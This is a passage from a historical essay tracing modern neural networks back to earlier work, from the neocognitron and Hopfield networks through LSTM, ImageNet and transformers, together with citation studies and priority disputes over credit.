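At about the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and complex cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small area. They proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring positions, and that cells at later stages combine these signals to detect more complicated features.

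Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this hierarchy into an artificial network. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes alternating layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, and C-cells, named after complex ones. Each S-cell takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points in the layer below. The S-cells are arranged in sheets, and all the cells in a sheet have the same weights but take input from different places, so the whole sheet detects one feature. A C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does.

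A row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. Let each S-cell subtract the left pixel of a neighbouring pair from the right one and replace negative results with zero:

| Pixels | S-cells | C-cell covering all four S-cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

When the edge moves, a different S-cell responds, but the C-cell gives the same output. Sharing weights also means the network has far fewer weights to learn. Fukushima's first layer of S-cells had 24 sheets of 16 by 16 cells, with about 150,000 excitatory connections but only 600 different weights.

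The neocognitron learned without a teacher. For each pattern, the S-cells that responded most strongly in their neighbourhood strengthened the connections from their active inputs, and the other cells in the same sheet changed in the same way. After 20 presentations of each of the digits 0 to 4, in varying positions, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer. The network also recognised digits that were shifted, distorted or slightly damaged. It could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning, and Fukushima's computer did not have enough memory to try a larger network.

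Fukushima acknowledged the influence of Hubel and Wiesel. In an interview for Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021), he said that the regrowth of severed connections between eye and brain had inspired the shared weights. The frog team had studied the same regrowth, but Fukushima cited neither its paper nor Pitts and McCulloch's 1947 paper. C-cells discard position much as Pitts and McCulloch's average does, but this resemblance is not evidence of influence. Fukushima was sceptical of moving a pattern to a standard position before recognising it, as engineers did in character readers, because noise and distortion make the right position hard to find.

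In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network with shared weights on handwritten digits from American envelopes. Such networks are now called convolutional networks, named after convolution, which means sliding one set of weights across an image. Wang and Raj name the neocognitron as the inspiration for these networks, and LeCun's papers cite it. The main change from the neocognitron was that the error at the output now adjusted the feature detectors in every layer.

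### Loops that settle and loops that learn

A McCulloch–Pitts net with loops stores memories by staying active, and its activity may cycle forever. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network with loops that always settles into a stable state. Hopfield cited McCulloch and Pitts, and his neurons also have two states, but his network stores its memories in the connection weights.

In modern notation, each unit is +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the designer sets the weight between every two units to the product of their values in that pattern, a version of Hebb's rule. To store several patterns, the designer adds up the products. The units then take turns to update, and each one adopts the sign of its weighted input. For the pattern + + − −, the weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. Suppose the network starts from the damaged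 copy + − − −. Unit 2 receives

(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

so it changes to +, which restores the pattern. The other units already agree with their inputs.

Hopfield proved that the network settles by defining an "energy":

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where s is a unit's state and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. In the example it falls from 0 to −6. A unit changes only to agree with its input, and every such change lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. The proof requires each connection to have the same weight in both directions. McCulloch's six-neuron circuit with circular preferences has no such energy, because it would have to keep falling all the way round and end where it began. The memory is also small. Hopfield estimated that recall becomes unreliable when the number of patterns exceeds about 15 per cent of the number of units.

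Other recurrent networks handle sequences such as speech and should not settle into a stable state. Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to train them by backpropagation. A network that runs for three time steps is equivalent to a layered network with three layers and the same weights in each, so a program can store the activity at every step, calculate the slopes backwards through time, and average the slopes for each shared weight.

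Long sequences and many layers both made networks hard to train. The slope of σ is never more than 0.25. If the weights are 1, an error signal that passes back through ten such units shrinks to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. Large weights can make the signal explode instead. By the late 1980s extra hidden layers often brought no benefit, and Schmidhuber writes that many practitioners took comfort in a theorem that one large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. He dates a full understanding of the problem to 1991, in work by his student Sepp Hochreiter. In 1997 the two published long short-term memory, or LSTM, in which a memory cell keeps its value by multiplying it by 1 at each step. Error signals can travel back through the cell without shrinking, and other units learn when to write to it and when to read it.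 The cell works somewhat like the 1943 neuron that re-excites itself, but its value is graded and its controls are learned.

### The 2012 and 2017 turning points

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per image. In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing entry, which relied on features that people had designed.

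The network had eight layers with about 60 million adjustable weights. It used shared weights, backpropagation and momentum, all in use in the 1980s. Momentum, which was already in the 1986 paper, adds part of the previous weight change to the present one. The network also used a function that replaces negative totals with zero. This function has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it does not shrink their error signals. Fukushima's S-cells had used the same function in 1980.

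The larger changes were in data and processors. The contest supplied 1.2 million training images. Two graphics cards made for video games trained the network in under a week. Schmidhuber estimates that such cards make training at least 50 times faster. He also lists several contests that deep networks had won since 2009, so the 2012 result was less sudden than it looked to outsiders. It convinced many of them because the margin was so large and the images so varied.

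The decisive change for language was a new architecture, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, so training cannot process all the words at once, and information from an early word has to be preserved through every later step. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets the network use information from any word directly when processing another. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, but the transformer removed the recurrence.

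For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for how relevant the other word is, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. In "the animal did not cross the street because it was tired", suppose that "it" gives "animal" a score of 2 and "street" a score of 0. If these were the only two words, the proportions would be

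e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and e⁰/(e² + e⁰) = 0.12

and the new representation of "it" would contain 88 per cent of the value of "animal" and 12 per cent of the value of "street". Backpropagation trains the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The cost is that every word has to be compared with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In 2020 other researchers showed that attention has the same form as one update of a modified Hopfield network, a resemblance that nobody had used to design the transformer.

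A transformer can process a whole training text in parallel. This makes good use of graphics cards, so researchers could train much larger networks on text from the internet. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with 6,600 in Minos in the 1960s. Enlarging Minos would not have worked, because it had no way to train hidden layers, but most of the methods in GPT-3 would have been useless on the computers of 1986.

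### Early ideas and their counterparts

Many neuroscientists complain that AI has moved away from brain research as companies concentrate on large models. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, tested this on 855,691 papers published in neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020, about 3 per cent of which had AI terms in the title or abstract. Fontaine used a language model to place papers with similar content close together on a map, then followed the citations between them. AI and neuroscience were still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases, but AI tools developed in one subfield rarely spread to others. The data cover AI within neuroscience, so they cannot show how much AI still takes from the study of the brain.

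In a 2026 chapter for a textbook on the shared theory of brains and machines, Dehghani recommends comparing old and new models by what they compute rather than by the words people use for them. The table below compares them this way.

| Early idea | Present counterpart | Kind of link | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch–Pitts neuron, 1943 | Unit in a neural network | Documented influence, through Rosenblatt | Graded output; learned weights; no absolute veto |
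| Nets with loops, 1943 | Recurrent networks | Documented influence on Hopfield | Weights store memories, and training sets them |
| Averaging over positions, 1947 | Pooling in convolutional networks | Resemblance | Pooling covers small areas, layer by layer |
| Hebb's rule, 1949 | Storage in Hopfield networks | Documented influence | Most large networks now learn from errors instead |
| Shannon's letter prediction, 1951 | Language models | Documented influence, through speech recognition | A trained network replaces the human guesser |
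| Samuel's learned evaluation, 1959 | Game programs that learn from self-play | Documented influence | The network finds its own features |
| The frog's feature detectors, 1959 | Feature maps in convolutional networks | Resemblance | Training creates the detectors |
| Simple and complex cells, 1959–62 | Convolution and pooling | Documented influence, through Fukushima | Backpropagation sets the weights |
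| Least mean squares, 1960 | Gradient descent in deep networks | Documented influence | Errors reach hidden layers |
| Gradient methods in control, 1960–62 | Backpropagation | Independent rediscovery | Weights replace control settings |

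## Why the history is often told as if it began recently

Several parts of today's neural networks have documented precursors from the 1940s and 1950s, yet published accounts of AI usually begin later. Dartmouth credited the 1956 workshop with having "launched the field of artificial intelligence" in *What Must Remain Human?*, its announcement of a conference for October 2026. In *Deep Learning*, a critical appraisal from early 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus acknowledged that the method had roots going back decades but wrote that "virtually everything changed in 2012", the year of the ImageNet result.

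A third date is 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In a 2025 column quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, the historian Thomas Haigh wrote that ChatGPT "took AI hype to a new level". Haigh was writing about public attention and investment, and 2022 makes the most sense as a starting date for those.

The name "artificial intelligence" came into use around 1956, a wave of research followed the 2012 result, and mass use began with ChatGPT. The ideas are older than all three, and there are several possible reasons why people often write as if they were newer.

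### New names for old work

The term "deep learning" does not appear in McCulloch and Pitts, Rosenblatt or Widrow, so a student who searches for it can miss their work. According to Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), Rina Dechter introduced the term to machine learning in 1986, and Igor Aizenberg and colleagues first applied it to neural networks in 2000. "Connectionism" is older and appears in Hebb's 1949 book. Engineers who used the least-mean-squares rule in modems called their subject adaptive filtering, and work on nerve nets in the 1940s belonged to mathematical biophysics or cybernetics.

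These changes in terminology affect what researchers find, because they search for literature by keyword. The sociologists Dominique Cardon and Jean-Philippe Cointet and the computer scientist Antoine Mazières needed about a dozen search terms, from "perceptron" to "deep belief network", to collect publications on neural networks. Their list still omits "cybernetics", "nerve net" and "least mean squares".

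Cardon and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan as saying in 2018 that Wiener's intellectual agenda now dominates under McCarthy's terminology. This is ironic, since McCarthy chose that terminology partly to keep away from Wiener. But as a statement about influence, Jordan's remark gives Wiener too much credit. Rosenblatt drew on Hebb and the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, and Wiener had no method for training hidden units.

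Haigh describes the opposite problem, in which the name stays the same and the methods change. In a summary of his talk *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, he calls AI an "overhyped intellectual brand" that people have attached since 1955 to "a rotating cast of technologies". He considers these technologies only loosely connected to one another or to cognition. In his view, AI researchers kept failing to build a human-like intelligence but made vital contributions to computing along the way. According to his slides, Haigh trained in computer science with an emphasis on AI from 1991 to 1995 before becoming a historian. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he discusses the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that "applied statistics" would have been a better name, and agrees that AI has always been a fuzzy marketing term.

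The brand argument explains how a workshop, none of whose dated talks covered training neural networks, came to count as their birthplace. Once people called neural networks "AI", they also traced them to AI's official founding. But some of the techniques are more closely connected than Haigh suggests. An expert system and a transformer have little in common, but gradient descent in a deep network extends Widrow's rule, and programs that learn games from self-play continue Samuel's work.

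### Anniversaries

A workshop has a place and a date, so people can celebrate its anniversaries. In July 2006, five of the participants, McCarthy, Minsky, Selfridge, Solomonoff and More, returned to Dartmouth for a fiftieth-anniversary conference. Such occasions encourage people to tell a simple story, but they also lead participants to record evidence against it. That year McCarthy again wrote down his recollections, including his doubts about how much the group had worked together, and Selfridge made his complaint about the neglect of earlier work.

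Dartmouth's announcement for the workshop's seventieth anniversary simplifies the story. It places both the coining of "artificial intelligence" and the "foundational question" of whether machines can solve problems once reserved for human minds in Hanover in 1956. However, the term was already in the proposal of August 1955, almost ten months before the participants met, and Turing had asked in 1950 whether machines can think. The Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the original workshop, also helped pay for the anniversary.

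Most of the conference was about topics other than the 1956 workshop. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) mentions more than two dozen panels, speeches and other presentations, including sessions on national security and teaching. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told one audience that AI was making everything happen faster. The workshop was the occasion for the conference, but few participants needed to examine what had happened there.

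The founders also had some interest in presenting the field as new. *Animo nullius* notes that Minsky, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), hoped to emulate Galileo and Newton by reducing the mind to its simplest parts. The article's epigraph is a remark by Dehatkadons, a traditional chief of the Onondaga Iroquois: "You cannot discover an inhabited land." The comparison with colonialism describes how researchers on automata and nerve nets could be left out of a field they had helped to create, though it is a heavy comparison for a dispute about academic credit.

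Anniversaries explain quite well why 1956 is a popular starting date for AI, but not why 2012 and 2022 are. They can even make AI seem older, because people who first heard of it in 2022 learn that it is 70 years old.

### Two camps and their ancestors

Symbolic and neural network researchers have also told different histories. Newell and Simon traced their work from Frege's logic through Turing to list processing. Histories of neural networks usually go from McCulloch and Pitts through Hebb to Rosenblatt. A reader of only one of these histories will miss many of the early ideas.

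Cardon and colleagues looked for this division in citations. For their study, which appeared in English as *Neurons spike back*, they collected three sets of publications from the Web of Science, a large index of scientific literature, in February 2018:

| Set | Publications | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 27,656 | "artificial intelligence" |
| Connectionist | 106,278 | "perceptron", "backprop", "deep learning" and others |
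| Symbolic | 65,522 | "expert system", "theorem prover", "Lisp", "minimax" and others |

In the first set, they identified the 100 most cited authors and linked those often cited in the same publications. An algorithm that looks for closely linked authors then divided them into two groups. Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton are at the centre of one group, which also includes Hopfield and the statistician Leo Breiman. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon are in the other.

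The second group also contains Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers who spent years attacking symbolic AI. Opponents appear together because people who write about a dispute cite both sides. The clusters therefore show which authors took part in the same discussion, but not who agreed with or learned from whom.

Cardon and colleagues used the other two sets to compare the academic impact of each approach from 1935 to 2005. Connectionist work led in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic work from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s. By this measure, neural networks had regained the lead more than 15 years before the ImageNet result.

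The earliest part of this comparison is the hardest to interpret. No paper from 1943 could contain the word "perceptron", which Rosenblatt coined in the 1950s, so works from the 1940s must have been counted because later authors cited them. An early lead for connectionism could mean that more people worked on nerve nets at the time, or that later neural network researchers were more inclined to cite their predecessors.

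The symbolic set probably also includes some papers unrelated to AI, because the search term "minimax" is common in statistics and "lisp" is also the name of a speech defect. Samuel's checkers program, which combined minimax search with learned weights, does not fit neatly into either set. Citation counts also give equal weight to every citation, whether the author built on the earlier work, criticised it or had never read it.

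The history that accompanies these figures has some of the faults it examines. It lists Rosen's robot Shakey among projects inspired by connectionism, although Shakey planned its actions with symbolic programs, and it calls Minsky and Papert's book an excommunication. But Cardon and colleagues also observe that deep learning papers still cite McCulloch and Pitts as their starting point, so neural network researchers have evidently not forgotten 1943. Work that neither camp claims, such as the control engineers' gradient methods, is more easily forgotten.

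### How far back researchers cite

Researchers learn some of their history from the reference lists of recent papers. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. About 62 per cent of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and only about 17 per cent were more than ten years old. The median age of cited works rose from 1990 to 2014, then began to fall.

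*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared language research with 20 broad fields between 1980 and 2023. It sampled 1 per cent of the papers in each field, with a minimum of 30,000, and calculated the average age of each paper's references when the paper was published. Language research had the lowest figure, 9.4 years, followed by medicine at 9.5. Machine learning was at 9.6, mathematics at 11.5 and history at 14.9. Medicine is an ancient subject, so a low figure does not prove that a field is young.

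Wahle and colleagues also found that researchers in many fields had begun to cite old work less. The drop was largest in language research, at 12.8 per cent from a peak in 2015, and was 5.5 per cent in machine learning. The average for all 20 fields peaked in 2019 and then fell by 2.2 per cent.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, disagreed about how widespread the change was. They examined about 300,000 papers that researchers had posted to a preprint server from 2013 to 2022, and found a sharp fall only in AI. The average age of references, in years, changed like this in seven of their 15 fields:

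| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Theoretical particle physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Nguyen and Eger blame the speed of the field rather than any special forgetfulness. Part of the effect is arithmetic. If the total number of papers in a field doubles every two years, half of them are always less than two years old, so an author who chose references at random would take about half from the last two years. Submissions in language research grew about 32-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every 22 months.

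Wahle and colleagues tried to allow for growth by dividing a field's average citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers. The decline remained, but this is a poor test because the measure falls as a field grows, even if citation habits don't change. If the average age stays at 10 years while the number of papers rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the result drops from 3.3 to 2.5. More persuasively, they found that in computer science, growth in the number of papers was associated with older references in the 2000s and younger ones in the 2010s, so growth can't be the whole explanation.

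Papers in some of the newest subjects cite even more recent work. Reward models, for example, score a language model's answers during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that papers on them from 2025 cite works that are 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on the closely related subject of evaluation metrics. Funding may also matter. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cited more recent work and less old work than papers without funding.

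Language models may slightly slow the trend if researchers use them to choose references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares six models' citations with those of human authors. The models tended to cite older works than the human authors did, even when the comparison included only works from before 2024, a period covered by every model's training data. The difference was largest for citations that contrast a paper with earlier research.

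These studies don't directly measure whether researchers have forgotten the 1940s. A work counts as old in them after ten years, so a paper from 2010 and one from 1943 fall into the same category. An average can also hide a very old reference. If 39 of a paper's references are three years old and the fortieth is McCulloch and Pitts, 83 years old in 2026, the average age is only five years. Researchers also use some old ideas so often that they no longer cite them. Someone who trains a model to lower its cross-entropy relies on Shannon's work even without citing him.

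Language researchers cited increasingly old work until about 2014, then turned to recent papers as deep learning spread through their field. This timing suggests that the 2012 breakthrough partly caused the shift. The preference for recent papers then helped to obscure the breakthrough's earlier history.

### Disputes over credit

In 2015 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature*. Schmidhuber replied the next month with nine criticisms, arguing that the three cited one another heavily and ignored the field's pioneers. Several of the omissions concerned his own group's work, so he had a stake in the dispute.

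His first example was Alexey Ivakhnenko, a Ukrainian researcher. In 1965, Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. Each new unit combines outputs from the layer below, and regression sets its weights so that its output is as close as possible to the correct answer. The method then discards units that perform poorly on a separate set of examples. Because every unit is trained to predict the final answer, the method avoids the problem that stopped the perceptron researchers, who had no targets for the units in the middle layers. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers, as many as the ImageNet winner of 2012.

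Schmidhuber also objected to the statement that most computer-vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. In 2011 his group had used one to win a contest in recognising traffic signs, with half as many errors as people made and a third as many as the nearest rival program. According to the Chinese summary *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, LeCun replied that reviewers had rejected countless papers on convolutional networks. Both men could be right, because a method can win contests while most of a field ignores it.

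LeCun saw no point in answering all nine criticisms. He argued more generally that people had thought of using the chain rule or convolution before, but had not understood how to apply them to learning machines or had not got them to work. He later told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber wanted whoever had the germ of an idea to receive credit for everything that followed. Schmidhuber answered that Einstein did not build GPS, and that science settles priority by publication and patent dates. In another article in the magazine, LeCun said that the difficult part often starts with turning an idea into something that works, and joked that one can write any theoretical statement in science as f(x) = 0.

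Their disagreement affects when the history begins. If the first publication of a method counts, deep learning goes back at least to 1965. If a method has to solve practical problems on a large scale, it begins in 1989, when LeCun's group used a neural network to read handwritten digits, or in 2012. The two men were partly answering different questions, both of them reasonable.

The quarrel resumed in 2024, when Hopfield and Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) cited "foundational discoveries and inventions" for machine learning with neural networks. It named Hopfield's associative memory and Hinton's method for finding properties in data, the Boltzmann machine. Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a mailing-list announcement of a discussion about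 the prize.

Schmidhuber's strongest evidence concerns Shun-ichi Amari. In 1972 Amari published a recurrent network that stored patterns in its connection weights and recalled them from similar patterns, as Hopfield's did ten years later. Hopfield's 1982 paper cites two later papers by Amari on another subject, but not the 1972 one. Hopfield therefore knew of Amari but had not necessarily read the 1972 paper, and he may have rediscovered the idea independently. Schmidhuber counts unintentional cases as "plagiarism" and allows that this one may be partly unintentional.

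He also grants that Hopfield added an analysis of how many patterns the network can store, and the energy argument for units that update one at a time. Amari's units all updated together, which Schmidhuber thinks makes little practical difference, but it can affect whether the network settles. For example, if two units joined by a weight of +1 start in opposite states and update together, they swap states forever. If they take turns, as Hopfield's proof requires, the first to update copies the other and the network settles.

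Schmidhuber's other objection to the prize seems stronger. He argues that modern AI depends on backpropagation and hardly at all on Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines. He is right about backpropagation, and the Academy did not give the prize for it.

Stephen Grossberg also claimed priority over Hopfield. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, posted to a neuroscience mailing list, Grossberg (2024) pointed to his own models of 1967 to 1972 and to a 1983 paper with Michael Cohen, which contains an energy-like function for a general class of networks and appeared before Hopfield's 1984 paper on graded neurons. The physicist Sara Solla replied that Grossberg was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which came out months before Cohen and Grossberg submitted theirs. Grossberg said they had first submitted it in 1980, to a journal that then stopped publishing.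 Solla also compared citations, 27,946 for Hopfield's 1982 paper and 3,344 for Cohen and Grossberg's. Grossberg answered that discovery and marketing are different things. Citation counts are good evidence of influence, but they cannot establish who was first.

Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, made the same distinction on behalf of Paul Werbos, who had connected backpropagation with neural networks. He compared Hinton's role to Voltaire's in promoting Newton's discoveries on the Continent without diminishing Newton's priority. Werbos was more forgiving, describing Hinton in the blog post *Who is the Real Paul Werbos* (2024) as "basically a well-meaning innocent bystander". Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the affair as a symptom of a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation.

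### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Most people judge a technology by what it does for them, and neural networks did very little that the public could see before the 2010s. Steady technical progress can make a technology useful quite suddenly. Suppose a program has to get 20 steps right to complete a task. If its chance of success at each step rises from 90 to 95 and then to 99 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 12 to 36 and then to 82 per cent. Users see that a program that used to fail now usually works, although researchers who measure single steps have seen only small improvements.

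Experts can have a similar experience. Cardon and colleagues begin their article with a French vision researcher's account of the October 2012 conference where the ImageNet result caused a sensation. The researcher says that Hinton had locked Krizhevsky in a box until the program worked, that Krizhevsky was about 17 and understood nothing about computer vision, and that his error rate was 17 per cent when his nearest rivals were at 27. The story was already turning into a legend, since Krizhevsky was really a graduate student and the published error rates were slightly lower. At the end of the account, Li Fei-Fei, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asks LeCun whether these networks are fundamentally different from the ones he invented in the 1980s, and he answers that they are exactly the same.

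The best explanation for why people remember 2012 and 2022 is that in each of those years a program did something that surprised them. New names and short reference lists make the earlier work harder to find, but both had existed for years by then, so they don't explain why people remember those dates in particular.

### The case for a recent beginning

One can also argue that the recent dates are broadly right. Patrick Winston, an AI professor at MIT, said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that neural networks had produced "no impressive results until computers grew up". Schmidhuber, despite his interest in pioneers, made a similar point in 2015. His group had set a record for reading handwritten digits in 2010 with an ordinary network on graphics cards, which he took as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. The forgotten work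 may also deserve less attention than historians give it. Wahle and colleagues accept that forgetting some old research makes room for new ideas.

This argument is convincing about performance. Nobody could have built ChatGPT in 1986, let alone in 1943, so an account of what AI can do may reasonably begin in the 2010s. The argument is less convincing about where the methods came from. Faster computers made backpropagation worth using on a large scale, but researchers had to work out the method first.

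A long history of AI can also be constructed after the fact. Schmidhuber traces simple neural networks to the least-squares method of Gauss and Legendre around 1800, Hopfield's network to a 1920s model of magnetism, and backpropagation to Leibniz's chain rule of 1676. The mathematical connections are real, but Leibniz was not trying to train anything, and if a shared formula is enough to count as an origin, the history has no natural starting point.

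Institutions and disciplines benefit from such ancestors too. After the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", according to Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. Three researchers who had studied the laureates' role in physics answered in a letter to *Nature*, which their research group reprinted (NERDS, 2024). They concluded that the prize was for physics, "not that it matters". *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, explains why it does matter to biological physicists that one path to the AI revolution led through their field. Fellous et al. (2024), the editors of *Biological Cybernetics*, felt they "must point out" that Hopfield had published some seminal work in their journal. In the headline of *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, which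 bring laureates and young scientists together, place the beginning of the AI revolution in the prizewinners' work.

People can date a field's beginning from their own entry into it. Grossberg recalled that when he started in 1957, as a first-year student at Dartmouth College, he knew of nobody else working on neural networks, and he said this was why colleagues called him the father of AI. But McCulloch, Minsky and Rochester, who had all worked on such networks, had attended the workshop on the same campus in the summer of 1956.
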